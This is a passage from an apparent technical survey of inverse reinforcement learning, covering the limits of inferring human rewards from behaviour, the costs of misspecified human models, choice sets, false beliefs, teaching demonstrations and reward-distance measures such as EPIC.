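Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its negative. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes very little code and leaves the policy unchanged. So the explanation that someone wants the opposite of everything they seem to want, and always fails to get it, is about as simple as the explanation that they mostly succeed.

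One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Some language could have a one-character command for the true human planner and reward, and in that language the right answer would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their result to "reasonable" languages, where operations such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign take little code. How little is a matter of intuition, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. But the objection is of little help to an observer, because designing the convenient language would require already knowing what people want.

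Their claim that a sensible account of a person must be much more complex than the degenerate ones is easier to dispute. They argue for it informally and state it as a conjecture. One reason they give is that such an account needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of the bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people disagree about what counts as rational. Psychologists studying the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, found that people disagreed about which choice was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

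One objection is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might itself run a planner on a reward, if brains work roughly that way. The sensible pair would then be only about as simple as the degenerate ones, and so would the pair with both signs reversed. Simplicity would therefore not pick out the right reward even if the conjecture were false.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the indifferent pair, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would rule out the standard degenerate pairs, but an observer could build new ones that split the complexity between the two in any proportion.

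### Assumptions about people

People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. If the theorems are right, people cannot do this using only behaviour and a preference for simplicity, so they must share further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number will be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

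Quite modest assumptions rule out several explanations for the behaviour of the mover in Y. If the mover tends to get what it wants, it does not hate Y. If it would act differently with a different reward, it is not indifferent. If its reward concerns rooms and trips, it does not simply want to do what it does. The remaining explanations are a rational mover with the stay reward and a short-sighted mover with the trip reward. To choose between them, the observer needs a more specific assumption about how far ahead the mover plans.

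Some normative assumptions concern what happens inside the person's head. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that only one other hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this round. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have the one hand that beats hers, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

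An observer who could read Alice's thoughts as a program might be able to tell her goals from her mistakes. One program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But the observer would have to assume that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and the quantities in a brain aren't labelled.

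A robot that can influence people needs normative assumptions too. Suppose it shows someone a manipulative advert and the person buys the product. The purchase could mean that the person now wants the product and is acting sensibly, or that their wishes have not changed and the advert has disrupted their planning. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a robot overrides someone's reward when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour has high regret under that reward. To apply this test, however, the robot must already have separated the person's reward from their planner.

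Another approach starts with a noisily rational planner that has many adjustable parameters and adapts it to the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early attempt at this as promising. The normative assumption is that people are close to noisily rational.

### What a slightly wrong model costs

Procrastination is an ordinary human failing that a standard model of rational choice does not predict. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of −1, finishing gives her an unknown reward, and finishing later gives her slightly less. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice leaves it until the last day.

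Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on Alice's choices with two models. The first assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it made it nearly certain that the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, the estimate of the paper's value rose only to about where it had started, because the model treated the whole sequence as noise. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to the immediate future. With that model, the learner never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

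A learner can make this sort of error and still predict behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A learner that identifies the goal but makes a few errors about how the work leads to it could easily predict fewer days correctly.

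Skalse and Abate ask in general which errors a learner can survive. Let f be the assumed model of the demonstrator and g the true one. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R̂ that makes the assumed model produce the behaviour it has seen:

f(R̂) = g(R)

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out when R̂ must have the same optimal policies as the true reward R, and when it must have the same policy ordering. The table gives the paper's results for a learner that has the correct dynamics and discount factor.

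| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the policy ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong β |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward. When only the best policies matter, the Boltzmann-rational model also tolerates some other errors, because it treats the most frequent action as the best one. If a person crosses from X 90 per cent of the time when the model predicts 73 per cent, the learner will overestimate how much better crossing is but still identify it as the better action.

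Inverse reinforcement learning has no such tolerance for errors in the discount factor or the dynamics. When Skalse and Abate first proved this, they assumed that nearly correct values for these would give nearly correct rewards. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that this is not guaranteed.

In the open rooms, suppose that a person with the trip reward and a discount factor of 0.5 goes back and forth. A learner assumes that the person is optimal with a discount factor of 0.49. The trip reward fits, but so does any reward that comes from it by potential shaping with 0.49. With a potential of −100 on Y, crossing from X earns −48, staying in Y earns 51, going back to X earns 100, and waiting in X earns 0. A robot that planned with 0.49 would go back and forth as the person does. A robot that planned with the correct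 0.5 would go to Y and stay there. The shaping terms for the two discount factors differ by

(0.49 − 0.5) × Φ(s′)

so, at the correct discount factor, the potential of −100 acts as a bonus of 1 for every step that ends in Y. If the error in the discount factor were smaller, a larger potential would have the same effect.

A wrong model of the dynamics can cause similar errors, as with the door that sticks half the time. In an example from Skalse and Abate, two rewards produce the same behaviour on a slippery floor, but on a dry floor one makes the agent go right and the other left.

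Skalse and Abate measure such errors with a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong by any amount, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 from the true reward, except in environments where the agent's actions make no difference.

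Small errors in the observed behaviour can be worse still. Behind the locked door, a Boltzmann-rational mover with β = 2 crosses from X 50.25 per cent of the time if it gains 0.01 from each step in Y, and 49.5 per cent of the time if it loses 0.01. These two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, but a slight error in measuring how often the mover crosses would lead an observer to infer the wrong one. Excluding rewards with tiny values would not solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward's values large without making the preference any stronger.

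These are all worst-case results, so one awkward reward function is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate recognise that prior knowledge about the reward can help. For example, if the learner knows that only one step in the environment earns a reward, a wrong discount factor need not change which policies are best.

### When the learner knows more about the reward

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study a learner that already knows the form of the reward and has to estimate only some parameters θ. They assume that the data determine a single value of θ.

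Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, a learner can get a person's reward badly wrong even if the person behaves almost exactly as its model predicts. They can construct such a person for any set of demonstrations, and the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely to happen in practice.

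They then prove a more hopeful result. If θ̂ is the learner's estimate, π\* the person's policy and π̂ the policy that the model predicts for the person's true reward, then on average

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL(π\*, π̂)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged here over the states the person visits. So as the model improves, the squared error in the reward shrinks at least in proportion.

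The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further does not make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this assumption.

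They also bound the effect of a wrong discount factor. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, the divergence is at most

2 |A| Rmax |γ̂ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̂)(1 − γ\*)]

where |A| is the number of actions and Rmax is the largest reward. The bound is proportional to the error in γ, but it becomes weak for patient people. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors near 0.99, it is about 40,000 times the error.

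The two-room example shows how this can be consistent with Skalse and Abate's results. Suppose the learner already knows that the mover gets θ for each step in Y and nothing otherwise. For a Boltzmann-rational mover with θ above zero, the log-odds of crossing from X are βγθ. If the true θ is 1 and the learner takes γ to be 0.49 instead of 0.5, it will estimate θ as 0.5/0.49, or about 1.02. This is an error of 2 per cent, whereas the same mistake could reverse a robot's plan when any reward was possible. Potential shaping can't mislead the learner here, because no shaped reward has the required form.

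Hong and colleagues tested their theory in small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In each test, the learner estimated a single number, such as the position of the pad. Some simulated demonstrators were short-sighted, some misjudged the dynamics, and others had not finished learning to play. In every case, small errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator came with small errors in the inferred reward.

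Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players, then blended it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy to produce increasingly accurate models of the players. The closer the model was to the human policy, the smaller the error in the estimated landing position.

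This is encouraging evidence about real human mistakes, though ten people playing one game is a small sample. The researchers could measure the error only because they had set the players' goal themselves. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate object that most real problems do not have a unique best-fitting reward, and that two rewards with similar numbers can rank policies in opposite ways. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they set ambiguity aside and suggest studying it together with errors in the model. The two groups disagree mainly about how much information a learner can have about the reward before it starts.

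### When mistakes are informative

A biased person may reveal more about their reward function than a rational one, if the learner knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated many kinds of biased demonstrator by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Changing the probabilities produced demonstrators who were too optimistic or who overestimated their control over events. Changing the discounting made them short-sighted, and changing the rewards made them give more weight to losses than to gains.

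In the locked rooms, short-sightedness is a bias that helps a learner tell the trip reward from the stay reward, as a lower discount factor does. With β = 2, a mover that looks only one step ahead crosses from X with probability 0.88 under the trip reward, but 0.5 under the stay reward. A learner can use this difference if it models the mover as short-sighted. If it models the mover as far-sighted, it will see a mover with the stay reward cross only half the time and wrongly conclude that the mover does not care about Y.

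Chan and colleagues found both effects in simulations. They first used 20 random environments, each with ten states and 64 candidate rewards. When the learner had the right model, every type of bias except the one about gains and losses could, at the right strength, lead to better inference than perfect rationality. But when the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior.

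In a driving simulation, the learner had to infer which of four rewards a driver had from how the driver merged into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the demonstration removed almost none of the learner's uncertainty. A driver who planned only three steps ahead and cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by going off the road. With a correct model of this driver, the learner removed about half of its uncertainty. Another IRL algorithm recovered a reward that gave 98 per cent of the possible return when the driver planned five steps ahead, and 86 per cent when the driver planned seven.

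In many cases, the learner needed to know only the type of bias, not its strength. For short-sighted people, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than using the Boltzmann-rational model. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that better models of people lead to better inferred rewards. The failures show how far ordinary biases can move people's behaviour from the standard model.

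Chan and colleagues simulated every person in these experiments because they could not have checked an inference about a real person's reward without already knowing that reward. Working it out would have meant making assumptions about the person's biases. The researchers suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, which would make the bias known in advance.

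### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. Someone new to a film service may watch a few documentaries and comedies before finding out that they like thrillers best. An observer that assumes the person's policy is fixed would treat the early choices as evidence that they like documentaries. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer while the person is still finding out what they like.

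They consider two assumptions about how the person improves. The weaker one is that the person's average loss per choice eventually falls to zero. If the person makes T choices a₁, a₂ and so on, their total regret must satisfy

max ΣR(a) − ΣR(aₜ) ≤ f(T)

where the maximum is over always making the same choice a, and f(T) grows more slowly than T. Computer scientists call such a person a no-regret learner. The observer can then do well by guessing that the most recent choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on these guesses loses at most 1 more than f(T) in total.

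The observer can't learn much else from such a person. Someone who watches only thrillers has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy all films equally. No method can tell these cases apart, so the observer's error per choice may never shrink, whatever it guesses about the other films.

The other assumption is that the person chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using their current estimates of how much they like each option, and that these estimates approach the truth. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option so far and takes logarithms. If β is 1 and the person has watched twice as many thrillers as comedies, the observer estimates that a thriller is worth log 2, or about 0.69, more than a comedy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of the observer's estimates falls towards zero if the person learns fast enough and keeps choosing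 every option reasonably often. The early experiments stay in the count, but later choices outnumber them. The researchers also prove a similar result for tasks with many states, where the observer recovers Q-values.

These results require the observer to know β and fix the total of the rewards by convention. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that their Boltzmann model also requires people to reach accurate estimates of what they like, which people with limited abilities may never do. A viewer who settles on thrillers too early, without finding out how much they would have enjoyed documentaries, looks just like one who has learned that they prefer thrillers.

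## When human and robot differ in options, knowledge or attention

A robot can infer the wrong reward even from someone who acts sensibly, if it interprets their behaviour as though they were in its own position. Suppose a robot watches a person in the open rooms cross to Y and stay there. The robot knows that the door opens from both sides, so it concludes that the person has the stay reward. But the person might have the trip reward and be too weak to turn the handle on Y's side, or not know it is there. Y might be heated, and the person might care only about warmth, which the robot cannot measure. Or they might have gone to Y just to show the robot the way.

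### Options the person did not have

A person's choice set contains the options they could actually choose from. The robot needs to know this set because the Boltzmann model compares the chosen option with all the alternatives:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′))

Here c is the chosen option, C is the choice set, θ denotes the reward parameters, and r(c) is the return of c under that reward. The sum runs over every option in C, so if the robot includes in C an option the person never had, it treats that option as one the person rejected.

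Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging stands out. The shopper never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

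The same thing happens with the person who cannot turn the handle. With β = 2, someone who could turn it would stay in Y with probability 0.34 at each step under the trip reward and 0.95 under the stay reward. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the person cross and spend three steps in Y, it will consider the stay reward about 20 times as likely as the trip reward. A robot that knew about the person's weak grip would still have even odds, because the person cannot leave Y under either reward.

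The opposite error does less damage here. If a person with the stay reward can open the door but the robot thinks they can't, the robot learns nothing from their decision to stay.

*I Know What You Meant* proves a general version of this for a perfectly rational person. When the robot's choice set is too large, it may contain something better than the person's choice under the true reward. The robot then rules out the true reward and can become certain of a wrong one. When the set is too small, the person's choice is still the best option in it under the true reward, so the robot never rules that reward out. In the worst case, the set contains only what the person did, which is the best option under every reward.

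In the paper's main example, a person uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry a cup of coffee, and the best they can manage is to spill 75 per cent of it. If the robot assumes they could have spilled any amount from none to all, it will infer that they wanted to spill coffee.

Waiting for the person to reveal their limits would take too long, because people who are trying to do well rarely show the worst they can do. Suppose the person can tilt the cup or turn it over, and β is 5. Even in 50 demonstrations, the chance of seeing the cup turned over is at most 29 per cent.

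The robot in *I Know What You Meant* builds a choice set from the person's demonstrations. It adds small random changes to them and works out what would have happened if the person had given fewer joystick commands or held the joystick steadier. If these easier alternatives would have spilled more coffee, the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright, and it can then carry the cup better than they did.

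Ten students tested the method on three tasks that the researchers had made hard to demonstrate. In the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The method estimated the true reward more accurately, and with less regret, than a Bayesian method that assumed the students could have demonstrated anything. It also did better than a method that used only the small random changes, and the students preferred it to both. The study was small, and the method has settings that may need tuning for each environment.

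### How large a choice set to assume

Freedman and colleagues classify a robot's errors about a person's choice set by whether the robot's set is too large, too small or only partly overlaps with the person's, and by whether the person had access to the best option in either set. They simulated 24 cases of each kind in grids containing lava. The table gives regret under the true reward, relative to a robot that knew the person's choice set, so a negative number means the error helped.

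| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Overlaps | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Overlaps | 2.059 |

The first two figures mirror each other because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one error into the other. Median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. A few extreme cases, including one with a regret of almost 25, produced the high average in the last row.

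These cases can arise when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose someone has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. If every other route the robot considers is shorter and crosses less lava, the robot will infer that the person likes lava and long journeys.

Ordinary habits of thought can also mislead a robot. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place where a task ends. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It interpreted the person's route through the lava as a rejection of the safer one, and its regret was 0.666.

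Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large choice set. If the set contains everything the person could have done, it usually includes something worse than what they chose, which prevents the most extreme errors. *I Know What You Meant* recommends a small set. The better choice depends on whether the person can usually take the best option. If they can, a large set does little harm. But people using an awkward joystick often cannot do what they want, and the table shows a mean regret of 0.228 for a large set in that situation. The mean regret for a set that is too small was 0.04, though the results varied so much that this comparison is only suggestive.

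The two papers' results also differ on confidence. Freedman and colleagues found that robots with too small a set of options tended to be overconfident, while *I Know What You Meant* found that they were too cautious. Both are possible when people choose noisily, because adding an option to the set counts against every reward that would have made that option attractive, and the reward the robot already favours may or may not be one of these.

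A robot can easily tell that its choice set is wrong when it sees the person do something it thought impossible. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then switch to a safe default behaviour. If the robot instead assumes the person had an option that was not available, their behaviour gives no such sign, and the robot would have to ask whether they had it.

### Mistaken beliefs

An action based on a false belief can look like the result of a different preference. A person with the trip reward who thinks the door is still locked from Y's side will stay in Y, just as someone with the stay reward would.

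An observer who knows exactly how often a person chooses each action can still confuse the person's beliefs with their rewards. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational mover with β = 2 and the trip reward can cross only from X to Y, and believes the door sticks half the time. Trying to cross is worth 2/3 to it and waiting is worth 1/3, so it tries 66 per cent of the time. A mover that believes the door always opens, but gets only 2/3 for the trip, will behave identically.

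In general, a policy leaves too many unknowns. In the two rooms, it consists of two probabilities, one for each room, but there are nine unknowns: four values for a reward that depends on the state and action, four for the mover's beliefs about where each action leads, and the discount factor. Researchers usually reduce the number by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that IRL methods which learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the dynamics, also make it implicitly.

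If the observer knows the reward, they can infer the beliefs instead. An observer who knew that the trip was worth 1 could infer the mover's belief about the door from the 66 per cent. Rawat and Rust describe economists who did this with professional tennis players. The economists could reasonably assume that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could estimate how the servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why the players' choices were not the best available.

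A household robot can rarely use this method because most of what people want at home isn't scored. Assuming that the person has studied the situation carefully may not help either, because attention takes effort. Rawat and Rust describe a model from 2020 in which people spend effort to get information and then act on an imperfect impression of the state. The model can estimate the reward and the effort of attention together, provided that people weigh the benefits of information against the effort of getting it.

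### Rewards written under a false belief

False beliefs can also affect a reward that a person writes down. In an example from *Expectation Alignment*, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has confused them, so any reward that seems right to the supervisor will make the robot press the wrong switch. The paper uses this example to prove that sometimes no single reward works in both the person's model of the task and the robot's.

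The example works because the robot cannot act once it reaches an end state, so it can earn a reward only for pressing a switch. If the reward could depend on the next state, the supervisor could give 1 for arriving in the safe state, and the robot would press the right switch despite the supervisor's mistake. However, people often reward the steps they expect to lead to a goal as well as the goal itself, and the rewards for the steps are reliable only if those expectations are correct.

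*Expectation Alignment* treats the written reward as a clue to what the person expects to happen. An expectation is a limit on how often the robot should visit certain states, such as never visiting an unsafe one. The paper's algorithm assumes that the robot knows the person's mistaken model. The person may want the robot to avoid a state if none of the best policies in that model visits it, and a state that all of them visit may be a goal.

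The robot then looks for a policy that avoids all the possible hazards and visits all the possible goals in the real environment. If there isn't one, it asks whether it needs to avoid or visit the states that cause the conflict. It repeats this until it finds a policy that works, establishes that none exists, or runs out of questions.

The researchers tested the algorithm in simulated grids of up to 144 squares. In some, the robot could use a moving walkway that the person did not know about. The simulated users answered an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions, depending on the type and size of grid. A simplified version of Inverse Reward Design, which involved no questions, failed to meet an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. The users always answered correctly, and the robot did not have to guess their false beliefs, so the tests do not show how well the algorithm would work with a real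 person whose beliefs were unknown.

### Features the robot cannot see

Two people can know the same facts about a room and still attend to different things in it. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's representation as its summary of what matters for a task.

A robot without a thermometer that sees a warmth-loving person go to Y, where the heater is, may conclude that the person likes Y. As long as the heater stays there, that conclusion perfectly explains what the person does, so more demonstrations would only strengthen the robot's mistake. If someone moved the heater to X, the person would follow it and the robot would stay in Y.

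A robot is more likely to notice that a feature is missing from its model if the feature varies while the robot is watching. Suppose the heater in Y works only on some days, and the person goes there only on those days. To the robot, the person seems to choose almost at random. This poor fit suggests that the model is missing something but does not show what, and someone who really did choose at random would look the same to the robot.

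Bobu and colleagues propose a measure of how well two representations match:

alignment = −min Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ dim(φ_R)

φ_R(o_R) is the robot's representation of its observations, and φ_H(o_H) is the person's. The sum runs over all sequences of states, and the minimum is over all linear maps F. The squared term is therefore small if a simple formula can recover the person's representation from the robot's. The last term is a penalty for each dimension of the robot's representation, because irrelevant features make it easier to learn coincidences. A robot that records only position would score well if the heater never moved, but badly once the sum included cases where it did.

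Nobody can calculate this score from behaviour alone, because it requires knowing the person's representation. The robot could ask the person to label examples, for example by saying how warm each room feels.

A designer could let the robot learn from raw sensor readings instead of a hand-written list of features. The readings may contain everything the person cares about, but the robot would need a very large and varied set of demonstrations to find it. A hand-written list needs less data but is likely to leave something out.

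Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and found few that measured alignment. In one comparison, robots that learned features one at a time from people had a third of the alignment error of robots that used raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

A feature trace can make such teaching easier by giving the robot many comparisons of a feature's value at once. For example, a single walk from the heater to the far corner could show that each point was warmer than the next. But neither a trace nor a spoken instruction to keep warm would help a robot whose sensors detected nothing related to warmth.

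### Showing and doing

A person who knows that a robot is watching may act differently to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allowed for this in Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning (CIRL), their game in which the human and robot share a reward that only the human knows. When the robot learns that the person wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for them, not for itself. The person has a reason to teach the robot because they benefit when it understands them.

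In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone who thought only about their own turn would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

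Starting with two staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips gives 92θ, and one of each gives 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a map, using 500 random rewards with 3 features and 500 with 10. The robot learned by maximum entropy IRL. In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while the teacher visited both good areas. Demonstrations designed for teaching led to less regret overall. They worked best when the robot expected the person to be moderately reliable. If it expected perfection, too many rewards predicted the same path, and if it expected randomness, it learned nothing.

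The first methods for solving CIRL exactly could handle only small problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the person still taught the robot, and the robot did better by interpreting the person's behaviour as teaching.

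People do teach in this way. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a study from 2016, reports two experiments in which people changed their behaviour when showing someone a task, much as a Bayesian model of teaching predicted. Standard IRL algorithms also learned more from these demonstrations than from people simply doing the task.

### Should a robot assume that it is being taught?

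A robot that assumes a person is teaching it can read too much into ordinary behaviour. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone out for an ordinary walk is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement. It will give a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed if it assumes an ordinary walk, but it will be certain that grass is forbidden if it assumes a lesson.

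Milli and Dragan prove that assuming a lesson is the riskier error. Let H₀ be a person who is just doing the task and H₁ a person who is teaching. R₀ is the robot that responds best to H₀, and R₁ is the robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the payoff that the person and the robot share, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best match for its own kind of person. The middle one holds because H₁, by definition, does at least as well as H₀ with robot R₀. So a robot that mistakes a teacher for someone doing the task does at least as well as one that makes the opposite mistake.

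They tested this with data from 60 people in one of Ho and colleagues' experiments. The participants crossed grids where each of three colours of tile was either safe or cost two points. Half were told only to score points. The other half, the teachers, also earned a bonus based on how well another person did after watching them. The teachers often visited several safe colours, and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles.

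As expected from the proof, robots built to assume that people were teaching did worst with people who were just doing the task. More surprisingly, they also did slightly worse than the other robots with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan found evidence that this second result arose because people differ in how much they teach. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching did not help. They also found that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse inferences about their rewards.

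The participants were teaching another person and might have taught a robot differently. But the results suggest that a robot should treat demonstrations as ordinary behaviour unless it has good reason to think otherwise. An instruction such as "show me what is allowed" might give it that reason, but the robot still would not know how well the person teaches.

### Testing the explanations

The robot that saw someone cross to Y and stay there could try to find out why by changing one thing at a time. If it pointed out the handle, someone who had the trip reward but had not known about the handle would start going back and forth. If nothing changed, it could hold the door open, which would help someone who was too weak to turn the handle. It could also say that it had finished watching, in case the person had only been showing it the way.

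A robot without a thermometer would probably not consider moving the heater. To learn about a feature missing from its model, the robot would have to ask an open question, such as what the person likes about Y. A question about beliefs, however, can change them. For example, asking people whether they know that the door opens also tells them that it does, so what they do next may be more informative than their answer.

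## Comparing two reward functions without training a policy

Researchers often test a reward-learning method on a task whose true reward they wrote themselves, so they can measure how far the learned reward is from the true one. A good measure should ignore changes such as potential shaping, which never affect which policies are best, and detect differences that would change behaviour in other environments.

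### Why subtraction fails

The obvious method is to subtract one reward from the other at every step, square the differences, average them and take the square root. Here are three rewards for the open rooms:

| Step | Trip reward | Shaped trip reward | Stay reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Y to X | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Stay in Y | 0 | −1 | 1 |

By this measure, the trip reward is farther from its shaped version (1.22) than from the stay reward (0.71), even though only switching to the stay reward can change what a mover does.

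*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also points out that multiplying a reward by a large constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Conversely, two very small rewards can be almost equal and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

Researchers have usually trained a policy on the learned reward and watched what it does, rather than subtracting one reward function from the other. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and describes two ways it can mislead.

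Testing a learned reward by training a policy on it gives a false negative when the reward is right but the training algorithm fails to find a good policy. Someone who sees only the bad policy cannot tell whether the reward or the training caused the failure.

Judging a learned reward by the behaviour it produces gives a false positive when a wrong reward happens to produce the right behaviour. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned a reward that ranks A above C and C above B. The robot correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the person's least favourite, instead of B.

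*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found a case of this in a simple gridworld. A learned reward closely matched the true one on an expert's steps but worked differently, and its values were badly off once the environment changed. The paper also describes a new environment in which an agent following a learned reward would go to an object that destroys the goal, and so earn a true return of zero.

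Training a policy is also slow and sometimes unsafe. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give healthcare and self-driving cars as settings where it would be unsafe to let a policy learn by trial and error just to check a reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids the rollout method because its tasks are so long that finding an optimal policy is intractable. It instead scores a learned reward by how closely the learned reward's ranking of a set of trajectories matches the true reward's ranking, whereas a trained policy would show only which trajectories the learned reward ranks highest.

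### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that can be computed without a policy. EPIC treats two rewards as equivalent, with a distance of zero, if they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling.

This makes EPIC a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between two different rewards. It is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. This is useful when the true reward is hard to evaluate. A benchmark's designers can evaluate it enough to build a stand-in within a distance ε of it, and anyone who later measures a learned reward against the stand-in then knows the distance to the true reward to within ε.

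The calculation starts with canonicalisation, which replaces each reward by a standard member of its family of shaped versions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are random variables. S and S′ are drawn independently from the same distribution over states, and A is drawn from a distribution over actions. The averages don't use the current environment's dynamics, so they include steps that may be impossible in that environment.

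Canonicalisation is a kind of potential shaping. The potential of each state is the average reward for a step that starts there. The last term shifts every reward by the same amount so that the average is zero.

To see why earlier shaping disappears, suppose someone has already shaped R with a potential Φ whose average over states is m. The four terms of the formula then change by

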